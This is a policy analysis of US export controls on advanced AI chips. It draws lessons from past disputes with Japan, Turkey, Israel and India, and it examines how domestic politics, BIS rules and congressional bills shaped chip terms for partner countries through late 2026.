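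The law that Congress passed in 1988 was much milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. The parent companies lost only their US government contracts, with some exceptions, according to CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, so Toshiba could still sell laptops and televisions to Americans. The law also exempted some spare parts to protect American customers. One customer told customs officials that it couldn't get parts for its equipment anywhere else (TariffLens). Toshiba Machine still expected to lose so much business that it announced cuts to its American operations before the ban began.

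Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over 10 years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Congress didn't name any of those companies in its sanctions. Publicity probably influenced which companies Congress punished as much as the seriousness of the violation did.

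### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey openly bought the S-400, an air defense system, from Russia. Its government confirmed in November 2016 that it was negotiating the purchase and finalized the deal in December 2017, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. The first shipment arrived on July 12, 2019, and the United States announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 program five days later.

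The Pentagon worried that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the F-35, a stealth aircraft. AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019) quotes a Pentagon official saying that Turkey could have either system but "cannot have both". He and a colleague described Turkey's removal from the program as a way to reduce the risk to the aircraft, separate from any sanctions that Congress required. This argument didn't depend on showing that Turkey had broken a term of the program, and it left Turkey little to contest except the technical risk. The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the risk baseless and complained that Washington had ignored its proposal for a working group with NATO.

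Removing Turkey from the F-35 program was fairly cheap for the United States. The Pentagon expected replacing Turkish suppliers to cost $500 million to $600 million, according to Defense One's *Ejecting Turkey from the F-35 Effort Will Cost At Least Half a Billion Dollars* (2019). GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2020 that the program had found new sources for 1,005 parts, though suppliers weren't yet making 15 important ones fast enough. Turkish companies lost more than $9 billion in expected work. Turkey had also paid for six jets that the United States kept in storage, at a cost of $1.4 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026), or roughly $1.7 billion according to Al-Monitor's *Will Democrats block Trump’s push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?* (2026).

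Congress made the removal much harder to reverse. In December 2019 it prohibited F-35 transfers to Turkey. The administration can't waive the prohibition until 90 days after it certifies that Turkey no longer has the S-400, has given credible assurances that it won't get another, and hasn't bought other Russian equipment that would endanger the aircraft.

A 2017 law, the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), also required sanctions for major arms deals with Russia. The first Trump administration didn't impose them on Turkey until December 14, 2020. Three days earlier, Congress had approved a defense bill requiring it to do so by a veto-proof majority, according to Akin Gump's *Turkey* (2020). The sanctions barred US export licenses for Turkey's defense procurement agency. Turkey's foreign minister reportedly said in 2025 that they had obstructed about $20 billion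 in purchases of F-16 parts.

Even so, Turkey kept the missiles for seven years. It refused an American proposal to send them to Ukraine, agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter jets and continued developing its own fighter, the Kaan. Turkey lost expected work worth at least 15 times what the United States spent on new suppliers, but that wasn't enough to make it concede quickly. Giving up the S-400 would have meant abandoning a $2.5 billion purchase and angering Russia.

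On December 1, 2026, President Trump said Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400 and would receive F-35s. But according to *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026), the State Department said its position hadn't changed. The two governments hadn't announced a recipient for the missiles or a timetable, and Russia says any transfer needs its approval. If the administration certified Turkey's compliance on December 31, it could waive the prohibition on March 31, 2027, at the earliest. Turkish companies would need a separate agreement to make F-35 parts again.

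The press has reported that the UAE is a possible recipient of the missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that sending them there might raise questions about the security of American military technology in the country. Washington could then have a dispute with the UAE similar to its dispute with Turkey, and the UAE now receives advanced AI chips without individual licenses.

### Israel and the Harpy drones

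In the 1990s, Israel sold China some of its Harpy drones, which find radars and destroy them by crashing into them. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*, the sale became public in 2002, after an American newspaper reported that several of the drones had appeared in a Chinese military exercise opposite Taiwan. In 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, a commission that advises Congress on China warned that the drones threatened command facilities in Taiwan and American forces in the region.

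The dispute became serious when China sent drones back to Israel for work. Israel said it was only repairing them under the original contract, according to The Forward's *U.S. Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet*. American officials believed Israel was upgrading the drones, called the work a violation, and demanded that Israel not return them to China. The distinction mattered because an upgrade, unlike a repair, would have given China a new military capability.

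Even if Israel was upgrading the drones, it was unclear what American rule it had broken. Sources at the Israeli embassy told the Jamestown Foundation that Israel needed no license to export its own technology. The United States instead relied on Israel's dependence on American weapons and aid, as it had in 2000, when it pressured Israel into canceling the sale of an airborne radar system to China. *Between Beijing and Washington*, a scholarly history of Israel's technology transfers, describes that episode.

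In 2005 the Pentagon suspended Israel's cooperation on the F-35 and other military projects. It also demanded details of more than 60 Israeli security deals with China, according to a Haaretz story relayed by AFP (2005). Contact between senior officials broke down so badly that the Pentagon reportedly did not answer Israeli phone calls.

The two defense ministers signed a classified memorandum on August 12, 2005. Israel agreed to adopt the controls of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, and to reorganize its own export control system, according to The Washington Times (2005). Israel also agreed to consult Washington on arms sales to China. A Pentagon spokesman denied that this gave the United States a veto (*U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*, 2005, reproduced by the United Nations). The Jerusalem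 Post's *Israel, US sign agreement ending tension over drones to China* said the agreement effectively did give the United States a veto. The newspaper's description seems closer to the practical effect, because Israel had just faced the consequences of ignoring an American objection.

The Pentagon withheld full cooperation until Israel carried out the agreement, according to The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*, and resumed technology sharing in steps. Israel set up a separate defense export control agency and passed a new export control law in 2007. It now operates 50 F-35s and has ordered another 25.

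### India's nuclear test and the fuel for Tarapur

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed. India promised both countries that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but inspectors had no right to check. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test peaceful.

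Whether India had broken its promise depended on the meaning of "peaceful". Records published by the National Security Archive show that India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. That interpretation wasn't absurd, because governments at the time were seriously considering nuclear explosives for mining and digging canals. In 1970 the United States had told India that it wouldn't regard any use of CIRUS plutonium in explosives as peaceful, but India had never accepted that interpretation.

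The American response eventually affected a different project, the Tarapur power station, which hadn't supplied the plutonium for the test. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply Tarapur's two American-built reactors with enriched uranium for 30 years. But in 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required countries like India to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities before they could receive American fuel. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (Leventhal, 2005) attributes the law to the discovery that American heavy water had helped make the explosive. Leventhal worked on nuclear policy in the Senate at the time, so he knew the law's history well but may have exaggerated the importance of the discovery.

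India could now accuse the United States of breaking its terms, because the 1963 agreement didn't require those wider inspections. According to Basu, President Carter had promised to do what he could "consistent with American law" to keep the fuel coming. In 1980 he approved two more shipments. The House voted to block them, but the Senate let them go ahead by 48 votes to 46. Two years later the governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and the first French shipment arrived in 1983.

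An American embargo on spare parts still hurt Tarapur. Business India (1993) reported that India had to cut each reactor's rated output by about 24%, from 210 to 160 megawatts. But the pressure affected only part of India's nuclear industry. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Parliament of India (1978) that none of the country's other nuclear power stations needed enriched uranium.

Wider restrictions probably slowed India's weapons program without ending it. The United States helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, India left a finished reactor idle for two years in the early 1980s because importing heavy water would have required it to limit the reactor to peaceful use. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

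Cooperation resumed after President George W. Bush changed American policy in 2005, as Kerr (2011) describes in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Congress created an exception for India in 2006 and approved a new nuclear agreement in 2008. India agreed to inspections at 14 of its 22 reactors but kept its weapons and the reactors that could support them. The United States dropped its demand for inspections at all of India's nuclear facilities, partly because it wanted closer relations with India as China grew stronger.

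### What restored cooperation?

| Country | American measure | Time until cooperation resumed | What the country did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Import ban on Toshiba Machine | Cooperation between the governments continued | Strengthened its export law and hired more investigators |
| Israel | Suspension of joint military projects | Months, followed by a gradual return | Created a new export control system and agreed to consult on China |
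| Turkey | Removal from the F-35 program, then sanctions | Over seven years, still unresolved in December 2026 | Said it would give up the missiles |
| India | End of fuel supplies and an embargo on spare parts | About 25 years | Accepted inspections at some reactors |

Japan and Israel could satisfy Washington mainly by improving their controls on future exports, which they could describe as improvements to their own systems even if they made them under pressure. Turkey had to give up a weapon it had chosen over American objections, and India would have had to open its weapons program to inspectors. This suggests that a chip partner will agree more readily to better customer checks than to a break with China. But Japan and Israel also relied heavily on American protection or aid, which could explain their quick responses just as well, and four cases are too few to tell which explanation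 is right.

In the Toshiba, Turkish and Indian disputes, Congress pushed for tougher measures than the president wanted. It softened the Toshiba sanctions after American companies realized what they would lose. American companies had less at stake in the F-35 dispute with Turkey because the Pentagon paid to replace the Turkish suppliers. Congress left its conditions on Turkey in place for years after presidents began looking for a compromise. The Pentagon handled the Harpy dispute largely on its own and could restore cooperation in stages as Israel made changes. Presidents who wanted to resume cooperation with Turkey or India had to satisfy a law or get Congress to change it.

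### How well do these cases apply to AI chips?

The Toshiba case is the most similar to chip smuggling, because private companies lied about their shipments to make money. But Toshiba Machine broke Japanese law, which already contained the restrictions Japan had agreed to in COCOM. No equivalent international agreement covers AI chips, so Washington can't simply ask Singapore to enforce its own export controls better, as it asked Japan to do. Malaysia's permit requirement is closer to the Japanese model.

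An import ban would also work differently because a Malaysian data center may sell nothing to Americans, whereas Toshiba sold them many products. If BIS carried out its threat to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, the restrictions would mostly hurt other Malaysian exporters and their American customers. Those customers would have the same reason to lobby against the restrictions as Toshiba's customers did.

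Chips lose value much faster than fighters or milling machines. The six Turkish F-35s are still worth having after seven years in storage. When the United States removed Turkey from the program, Nvidia's leading data center chip was the V100, which has a TPP of about 2,000, well below today's main US control limit. A B300 has about 27 times as much. A partner that waited seven years for new chips, as Turkey did for its jets, would be far behind, so even a suspension of a few months, like Israel's, could put it under serious pressure.

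However, the fast aging of chips also makes late discovery more harmful. The Soviet Union had used its milling machines for over two years before the scandal broke, and they were still useful for decades more. A smuggler's customer that used AI chips for two years would already have had them when they were most valuable. Japan's reforms could prevent another sale, but similar reforms in a partner country would do little about a model already trained on smuggled chips.

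None of these cases was quite like remote access. The Soviet Union needed the machines in Leningrad, but Alibaba can use chips in Malaysia without moving them. The CIRUS dispute is the closest comparison, because India kept the reactor where it was supposed to be but used it for something the United States considered forbidden. The 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule is much easier to apply than the word "peaceful", but it still leaves room for argument over who controls a customer and whether linked data centers count as one.

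Data center operators that already had Chinese customers before the November 2026 rule could argue, as India did over Tarapur, that the United States added new terms after they bought their equipment. Many of them had never agreed to limit their rentals, just as India had never agreed to inspections of all its nuclear sites. But India's government could negotiate for it, and a French supplier could replace the American fuel. A Malaysian operator has no comparable replacement for Nvidia while Huawei struggles to make enough chips for China, so it will probably have to accept the new terms even if its complaint is fair.

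## How does domestic pressure in the exporting country change the terms?

A partner negotiates its chip terms with the president's officials, but others in the US can change those terms later, including the next president, Congress, rival departments and companies that want the chips for themselves. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game, in which each government negotiates both with the other government and with the people at home whose support it needs, such as legislators, ministries and industries. He called the range of agreements those people would accept a "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

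Suppose the strictness of chip terms runs from 0, meaning no conditions, to 10, meaning no chips. If Americans will accept anything from 4 to 8, and the UAE anything up to 6, the two governments can settle between 4 and 6. If opinion in Washington then hardens and the American range becomes 7 to 9, a deal made at 5 is too lenient for the Americans, even though the UAE has kept every promise. If the range becomes 1 to 5 instead, the UAE can ask for easier terms.

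Putnam also pointed out that a narrow range of acceptable deals can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that Congress would reject anything weaker. But it also makes "involuntary defection" more likely, in which a government breaks a deal because it has lost support at home.

In Putnam's theory, domestic actors mainly use their power when they ratify an agreement, for example by voting on a treaty. Chip terms rarely face such a vote. BIS sets most of them by regulation or license and can change them the same way, so domestic pressure often comes after chip shipments have begun, and it can change direction more than once.

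### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. It divided the world into 18 close allies with almost unlimited access to chips, embargoed countries such as China with almost none, and a large middle group that would receive limited amounts. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe the rule as a compromise between keeping control of powerful AI, promoting American products, and using chips as leverage over other governments.

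Each middle-group country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double this for a country that made satisfactory security commitments to the US government, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The 35,000 GB300s that Commerce later approved for G42 have a combined TPP of about 1.9 billion, which would have exceeded even a doubled allocation for the whole UAE. G42 could still have sought approval as a validated end user. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that this status could give one company over six times its country's default allocation.

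Without that status, companies would have raced each other for their country's quota. The law firm compares the system to wartime rationing and names India, Israel, Poland and the UAE among the countries in the middle group. The European Commission immediately objected that BIS had restricted some EU members. According to the list of allies in Mondaq, BIS had put 17 of the 27 members in the middle group, although the EU is a single market.

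American companies objected too. Oracle and Nvidia warned that the rule would push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, questioned a system that put Israel in the same group as Yemen. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, warning that buyers would turn to "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China. The new administration called the rule too complex and bureaucratic, but it also considered tightening one part by lowering the limit on license-free orders from about 1,700 H100s to 500.

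In May 2025, shortly before the compliance date, Jeffrey Kessler told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule (Mondaq, 2025). A promise not to enforce a rule takes effect immediately and doesn't require officials to agree on a replacement. It also leaves the old text in the regulations, which contributed to the later dispute over whether suppliers needed licenses for Chinese-owned companies in Malaysia.

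Commerce promised a simpler rule, but by late July officials were debating whether to replace the old one at all, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). The administration was looking for concessions it could offer or withhold in trade talks with China. It also preferred to negotiate chip access with one country at a time, as it did with the UAE.

#### What the gap allowed

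For the 18 months between the missed compliance date and the November 2026 rule, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy any number of controlled AI chips without a license, as long as it had no parent in China or another embargoed country and intended no prohibited use. The Diffusion Rule could have made a large difference. Megaspeed's order for 440 Blackwell systems, tied to its agreement with Alibaba's Singapore unit, would have had a combined TPP of about 1.1 billion, well above the rule's default allocation for all of Malaysia.

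A license requirement would also have let BIS limit who used the chips. According to Mondaq, licenses for the Middle East and other destinations usually barred Chinese companies from using the chips, even remotely. BIS could have put the same condition on a license for Malaysia.

The rule might not have stopped the diversion. A smuggler can lie on a license application, and Megaspeed was already buying chips in 2023, before the rule existed. BIS would also have had to process many more applications with the same staff. But during the gap, BIS gave up a chance to ask questions before the chips left the factory and had to investigate afterward.

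#### Who gained from rescission

According to National Law Review, BIS removed the country groups, the allocations and the controls on AI model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) when it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. This had opposite effects on countries that the rule had treated alike. A Polish company can now buy controlled AI chips without a license unless it has a restricted owner or use, while a Malaysian company without an American parent needs a license for every purchase.

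The new rule is stricter for small Malaysian buyers than the one it replaced, because BIS abolished the exception that would have let each of them receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Large Malaysian buyers no longer face a national quota, but BIS can still refuse their applications.

An American dispute over China can affect a partner that has little to do with it, such as Israel. The November rule also tightened controls on who may use foreign factories to make advanced chips, because Chinese designers had been doing so. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, so these designers will face immediate disruption unless they already hold a separate approval.

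### Changes that don't appear in the rules

BIS can change a buyer's access without amending anything, by approving licenses slowly or not at all. In spring 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July Lutnick said sales could resume. But Nvidia was still waiting for a license in early August, according to a Reuters report relayed in Liberal.gr's *Το υπουργείο Εμπορίου των ΗΠΑ φέρεται να καθυστερεί τις άδειες*. Reuters attributed the backlog at Commerce to staff losses and a breakdown in communication with industry.

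From outside, it's hard to tell a licensing backlog from a deliberate refusal. A partner that has had no decision on a license after six months doesn't know whether to offer Washington better security, complain to the president or wait. Slow licensing can also hide a disagreement inside the government, since an official who opposes a sale can delay it without openly contradicting the president.

The same applies when BIS doesn't punish a company. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had held off adding DeepSeek, the Chinese memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. The gap between new listings was the longest in over a decade. The legal standard for listing a company hadn't changed, but suppliers could reasonably have concluded that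 enforcement had become less likely.

Lobbying can affect both the rules and how BIS applies them. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump, as Lau and colleagues recount. The US government was to receive 25% of the proceeds, which gave it a financial reason to approve sales. The lobbying probably helped, but Trump also wanted a better trade relationship with China, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

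Even after Trump's decision, Nvidia sold few of these chips. Reuters reported that by May 2026 about 10 companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia later complained that reviews had taken more than half a year. Partners should therefore judge their access by deliveries as well as by presidential announcements.

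### Why did Washington tighten the terms in November 2026?

The November 2026 rule reversed more than a year of mostly looser policy. BIS announced it less than two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress and while Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal over Huang's relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed. It's tempting to conclude that the election or the scandal produced the rule. The order of events supports only part of that story:

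| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Officials in other departments begin pressing Commerce to act on Megaspeed |
| May and August 2026 | Trump approves action against suspected diversion |
| October 29 | The New York Times reports US suspicions about Alice Huang and her closeness to Nvidia's chief executive |
| November 3 | Democrats win majorities in the House and Senate |
| November 5 | Trump approves action again |
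| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| November 16 | BIS announces the new rule |
| November 19 | The rule takes effect, and a House committee releases chip licensing records |
| November 23 | Nvidia reinstates Huang, and BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |

The accounts of Trump's three approvals come from Axios, an American news site, which relied on anonymous senior officials. According to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*, Bessent challenged Lutnick over Megaspeed at the White House on November 5, in front of the secretaries of state and defense and the US trade representative. Lutnick warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war with China. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who sided with Bessent, and then told the officials to go ahead. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted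 Lutnick.

If Axios's account is right, several departments wanted tighter controls well before voters or the press got involved. Intelligence officials had their own reasons for wanting them. A classified memo in May had already raised concerns about Alice Huang, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Commerce Secretary Reportedly Blocked Crackdown on Suspected Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. The memo could help explain why Trump first approved action that month.

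Commerce had been promising to replace the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, and National Law Review calls the November rule "long-awaited". The text sets a numerical threshold, defines linked data centers and rewrites the controls on chip factories. Officials probably didn't draft all of that in the 13 days after the election, although they could have changed parts of it.

The change seems to have been in who wrote the rule. Commerce is normally responsible for export rules, but in its announcement BIS described this one as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read that wording as a sign of the split over whether to issue the rule at all. Commerce published it days after Bessent complained on television that Commerce was holding up the listing of Megaspeed.

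The scandal therefore probably made it harder for Commerce to keep delaying a policy that other departments already wanted. The timing and the unusual credit to Treasury are consistent with this. The evidence that the election influenced the policy is weaker, because Democrats would not control any committee until January and nobody has published evidence that the result changed the policy's text. The administration may still have preferred to write its own restrictions before a hostile Congress wrote stricter ones.

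BIS announced the rule during talks between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, around a Pacific summit (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). This counts against the theory that trade talks always prevent tighter controls. Lutnick had feared China's reaction, but by November waiting had apparently become the greater political risk.

#### A partial reversal

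The new rule restricted data centers in partner countries but left the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China in place. On November 13 Bessent complained that Trump had made it clear China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more and faster memory, so whether it counts as "above" the H100 depends on the measure. A week later Bessent said no further restrictions on older chips were needed, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

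Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers H200 exports from the United States to China case by case, but it still presumes that it will refuse licenses for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. On paper, Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia, where US inspectors could visit more easily. This is hard to explain to a partner country. One possible reason is that the rule covers only direct exports from the United States, where an American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. That makes the trade easier to count and the government's 25% easier to collect.

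The U.S. decision about China quickly affected partner countries. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, canceled a $150 million contract to lease B300 chips at a data center in Indonesia because of it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

### What Congress can reveal

On the day the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally confidential licensing records. The Export Control Reform Act lets the committee release them if it decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. The records showed that by May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million the two sellers had requested. The committee published the records three days after BIS announced the rule, so their release can't have caused the announcement.

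These approvals were much larger than what partners had received. If every chip is counted as an H200, their combined TPP was about 14 billion, over seven times that of G42's 35,000 GB300s. More than 30% of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as having ties to the Chinese military, including Tencent and Alibaba. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review.

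Although these chips were approved, most had probably not shipped. Nvidia said in November that it had made only "limited shipments" and had stopped them. BIS replied that it had followed its published rule and kept Congress informed. The records are better evidence of what Commerce was willing to allow than of how much computing power China received.

In October 2021, the committee had similarly released data showing that BIS had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei in about six months, according to Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics On Export Licenses To Huawei And SMIC* (2021). Commerce called the data an "arbitrary snapshot" that risked politicizing licensing, and said that companies used only about half of all licenses, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. Its objection had some merit, since 80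 of the 113 licenses covered goods that needed a license only because Huawei was on the Entity List. The H200 records are harder to dismiss this way because they all concern controlled AI chips.

A Republican's 2021 request was for records that would embarrass a Democratic administration, but in 2026 the committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, released records that embarrassed a president of his own party. His decision suggests that chip exports had become a risk for the administration even among its allies.

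The committee that can publish Alibaba's approvals could probably also publish G42's undisclosed security conditions. A Democrat will lead the committee from January. If the conditions turn out to be weak, the UAE could face demands to renegotiate them despite having complied.

#### Hearings

Congress can also demand testimony. Huang was due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Lutnick was due before it on December 10, according to a CBS report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Democrats have told Lutnick to preserve his records on Nvidia exports, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions.

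A hearing can make officials more cautious about the next license, even though it doesn't change any license. An official who expects to explain an approval under oath has more reason to ask for inspections or to delay. This caution could improve security, or it could lead BIS to refuse good applications because refusals attract less criticism.

The new Congress will have the votes to keep asking. Lau and colleagues give Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. That category is broad, and many of these voters may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills rather than chips in Malaysia.

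### What the bills would change

A statute could limit the president's choices in a way a hearing can't. By December 1, 2026, lawmakers were circulating language for the annual defense bill that drew on several chip bills, but none of it had become law. Both Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions. As of November 23, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to countries including China, but the House-passed version had nothing comparable, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers still had to agree on the text.

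Defense bills are a useful way to pass chip export provisions because Congress passes one almost every year and presidents are reluctant to veto them. But lawmakers make last-minute trades over these bills and can drop a provision that has broad support.

#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

As introduced, this House bill would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China. Congress could then block a license by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, long before the Nvidia scandal, so support for tougher controls wasn't only a reaction to it.

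The blocking power is limited because a joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, and a president whose department wants to approve a license would probably veto it. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto. Given the majorities reported for the next Congress, at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Congress has had a similar power over major arms sales for decades and has never stopped one this way.

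The notice requirement could have more effect. Congress made the H200 approvals public about six months after the last one. Under a law like this one, congressional committees would learn about each covered license while Commerce could still change its decision.

Lawmakers later revised the bill to permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. This version matters much more to partners. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian operator can ask BIS for a license to rent a large number of chips to Alibaba. A statutory ban could remove that option and leave BIS with nothing to offer the operator in return for better security.

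Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that enough Republicans might back tighter controls to override a veto by Trump, which could make such a ban possible. But even Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican who expects tough oversight, acknowledged that members who criticize Nvidia in November may vote differently if the president asks them to.

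#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act applies to chips everywhere, so it would change partners' terms more directly than the original AI OVERWATCH Act. As introduced in May 2025, it would give Commerce six months to require that controlled AI chips have location verification before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

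The bill hadn't become law by December 1, but lawmakers included parts of it in their drafts of the defense bill. Nvidia has decided to require location checks from some overseas cloud providers, so the bill would change less in practice. But a company can reverse such a policy when public attention fades, and Nvidia's policy doesn't bind its competitors.

Lawmakers may also include the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on rented computing power that the House has passed. It would affect partners less than a ban would, because BIS would still decide which rentals to license.

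### Should American buyers come first?

Some American demands have little to do with whether a partner can be trusted. If chips are in short supply, each one sent abroad is one that an American company can't buy.

The GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren supported in 2025, would have given American buyers the first chance to buy advanced chips. Before exporting them to China or another embargoed country, a seller would have had to certify that American customers weren't waiting for them and that the foreign buyer wasn't getting better terms. The Senate included the act in its version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026. Nvidia argued that the act was unnecessary because its sales abroad didn't deprive American customers of anything. The White House also opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill in December 2025.

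About a month later, BIS adopted similar conditions for chip sales to China. Under its January 2026 rule, a seller must certify that:

- exports won't delay any existing or new order for its advanced chips from customers in the United States, allowing for normal delivery times;
- making the chips won't divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- the total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau won't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.

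If $T_{\text{US}}$ is the total TPP of a model that a company has shipped to American customers since launch, the last condition is:

$$T_{\text{China}} \le 0.5 \times T_{\text{US}}$$

To send all 879,868 approved chips to China, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped at least 1.76 million of the same models to American customers. Sending the 3.4 million they requested would require at least 6.8 million. The cap could therefore be one reason BIS approved only about a quarter of the request, although the published figures don't show this.

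BIS can use sales records to check compliance with the cap, but checking whether an H200 took factory capacity away from an American buyer would be much harder. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produces the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips with closely related processes. When capacity is scarce, almost any H200 could arguably have been a Blackwell instead. Officials could therefore use this condition to stop every sale, or they could accept the seller's word.

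#### Could these conditions spread to partners?

The January conditions apply only to China and Macau, but the argument for them is in some ways stronger for a partner like the UAE. G42 is buying the newest chips, Blackwells, which American companies want more than H200s, so its orders compete directly with American orders.

The quantities approved for G42 so far are too small to make much difference to American buyers. But the 500,000 chips for a one-gigawatt site would cost the equivalent of about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, and an American company waiting for its own chips would notice an order that large. G42 could answer that much of its planned campus is for OpenAI, so some of the computing power would serve American companies.

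Trump has also talked about restricting data centers that American companies operate abroad, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear how his remarks might become policy. Such a restriction would conflict with the administration's rules for Malaysia and the UAE, which make it easier for American companies to import chips than for most local operators. If Washington then told Microsoft to build at home, a partner that had come to rely on Microsoft would be left without its own chips or an American company's.

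### The case for looser terms and the case for tighter ones

Supporters of looser terms argue that other countries will buy AI chips from someone, and that the United States gains money and influence if the seller is American. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that blocking the company from China would give the world's largest chip market to local rivals whose products can increasingly do the same work. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, similarly warned that blocking Nvidia's H20 chip could mean losing ground to Chinese companies.

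The numbers partly support both sides. The 879,868 approved chips would have had more than twice the combined TPP of the 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that Huawei hoped to make in 2026. Sales on that scale could have taken many customers from Huawei, but they could also have greatly increased China's AI computing power, which the controls are supposed to limit. "All they're doing is helping China", Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said of the H20 decision.

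Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues for tighter terms partly because of what happens outside China. He calls the Megaspeed controversy "just the tip of the iceberg" and points to both smuggling and remote access. The Institute for Progress estimates that the two supply almost half of China's AI computing power, which supports his argument more than any single scandal does. If the estimate is roughly right, limits on direct sales restrict only part of China's supply while data centers in partner countries remain open to Chinese customers.

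Some of the evidence for tighter terms is less relevant to data center chips. Talking Points Memo points out that Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia's Jetson computers in Russian weapons. But these are small devices available on resale markets, and a license requirement for data center chips in Malaysia would not affect them.

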